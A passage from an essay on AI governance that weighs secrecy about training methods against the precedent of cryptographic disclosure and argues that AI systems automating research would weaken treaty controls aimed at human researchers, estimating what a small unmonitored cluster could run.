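Secrecy about a weak cryptographic code can also end once its users have switched to another. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Secrecy about a training method has no such end date, so a government that delayed publication would need a plan for using the time it gained, such as fixing software or screening DNA orders. The cryptography case is therefore a good model for handling a few specific findings but not for restricting a whole field.

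### When AI systems do the research

All these controls on people assume that people make the discoveries. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't clearly able to advance AI research much, so their treaty would let people keep running them. That assumption is weaker now that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts on the tasks in TasteVal. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could automate the work.

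An AI system that does research doesn't attend conferences or change employers, and interviewing its operators would reveal little if they were determined to hide its work. It needs chips, but perhaps not many. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty leaves unmonitored, could run about 67 of TasteVal's 40-hour attempts a week, not counting the compute needed to run the model itself. To stop automated research, inspectors would have to monitor how people run models on clusters that small, which is much harder than finding the large clusters used for training.
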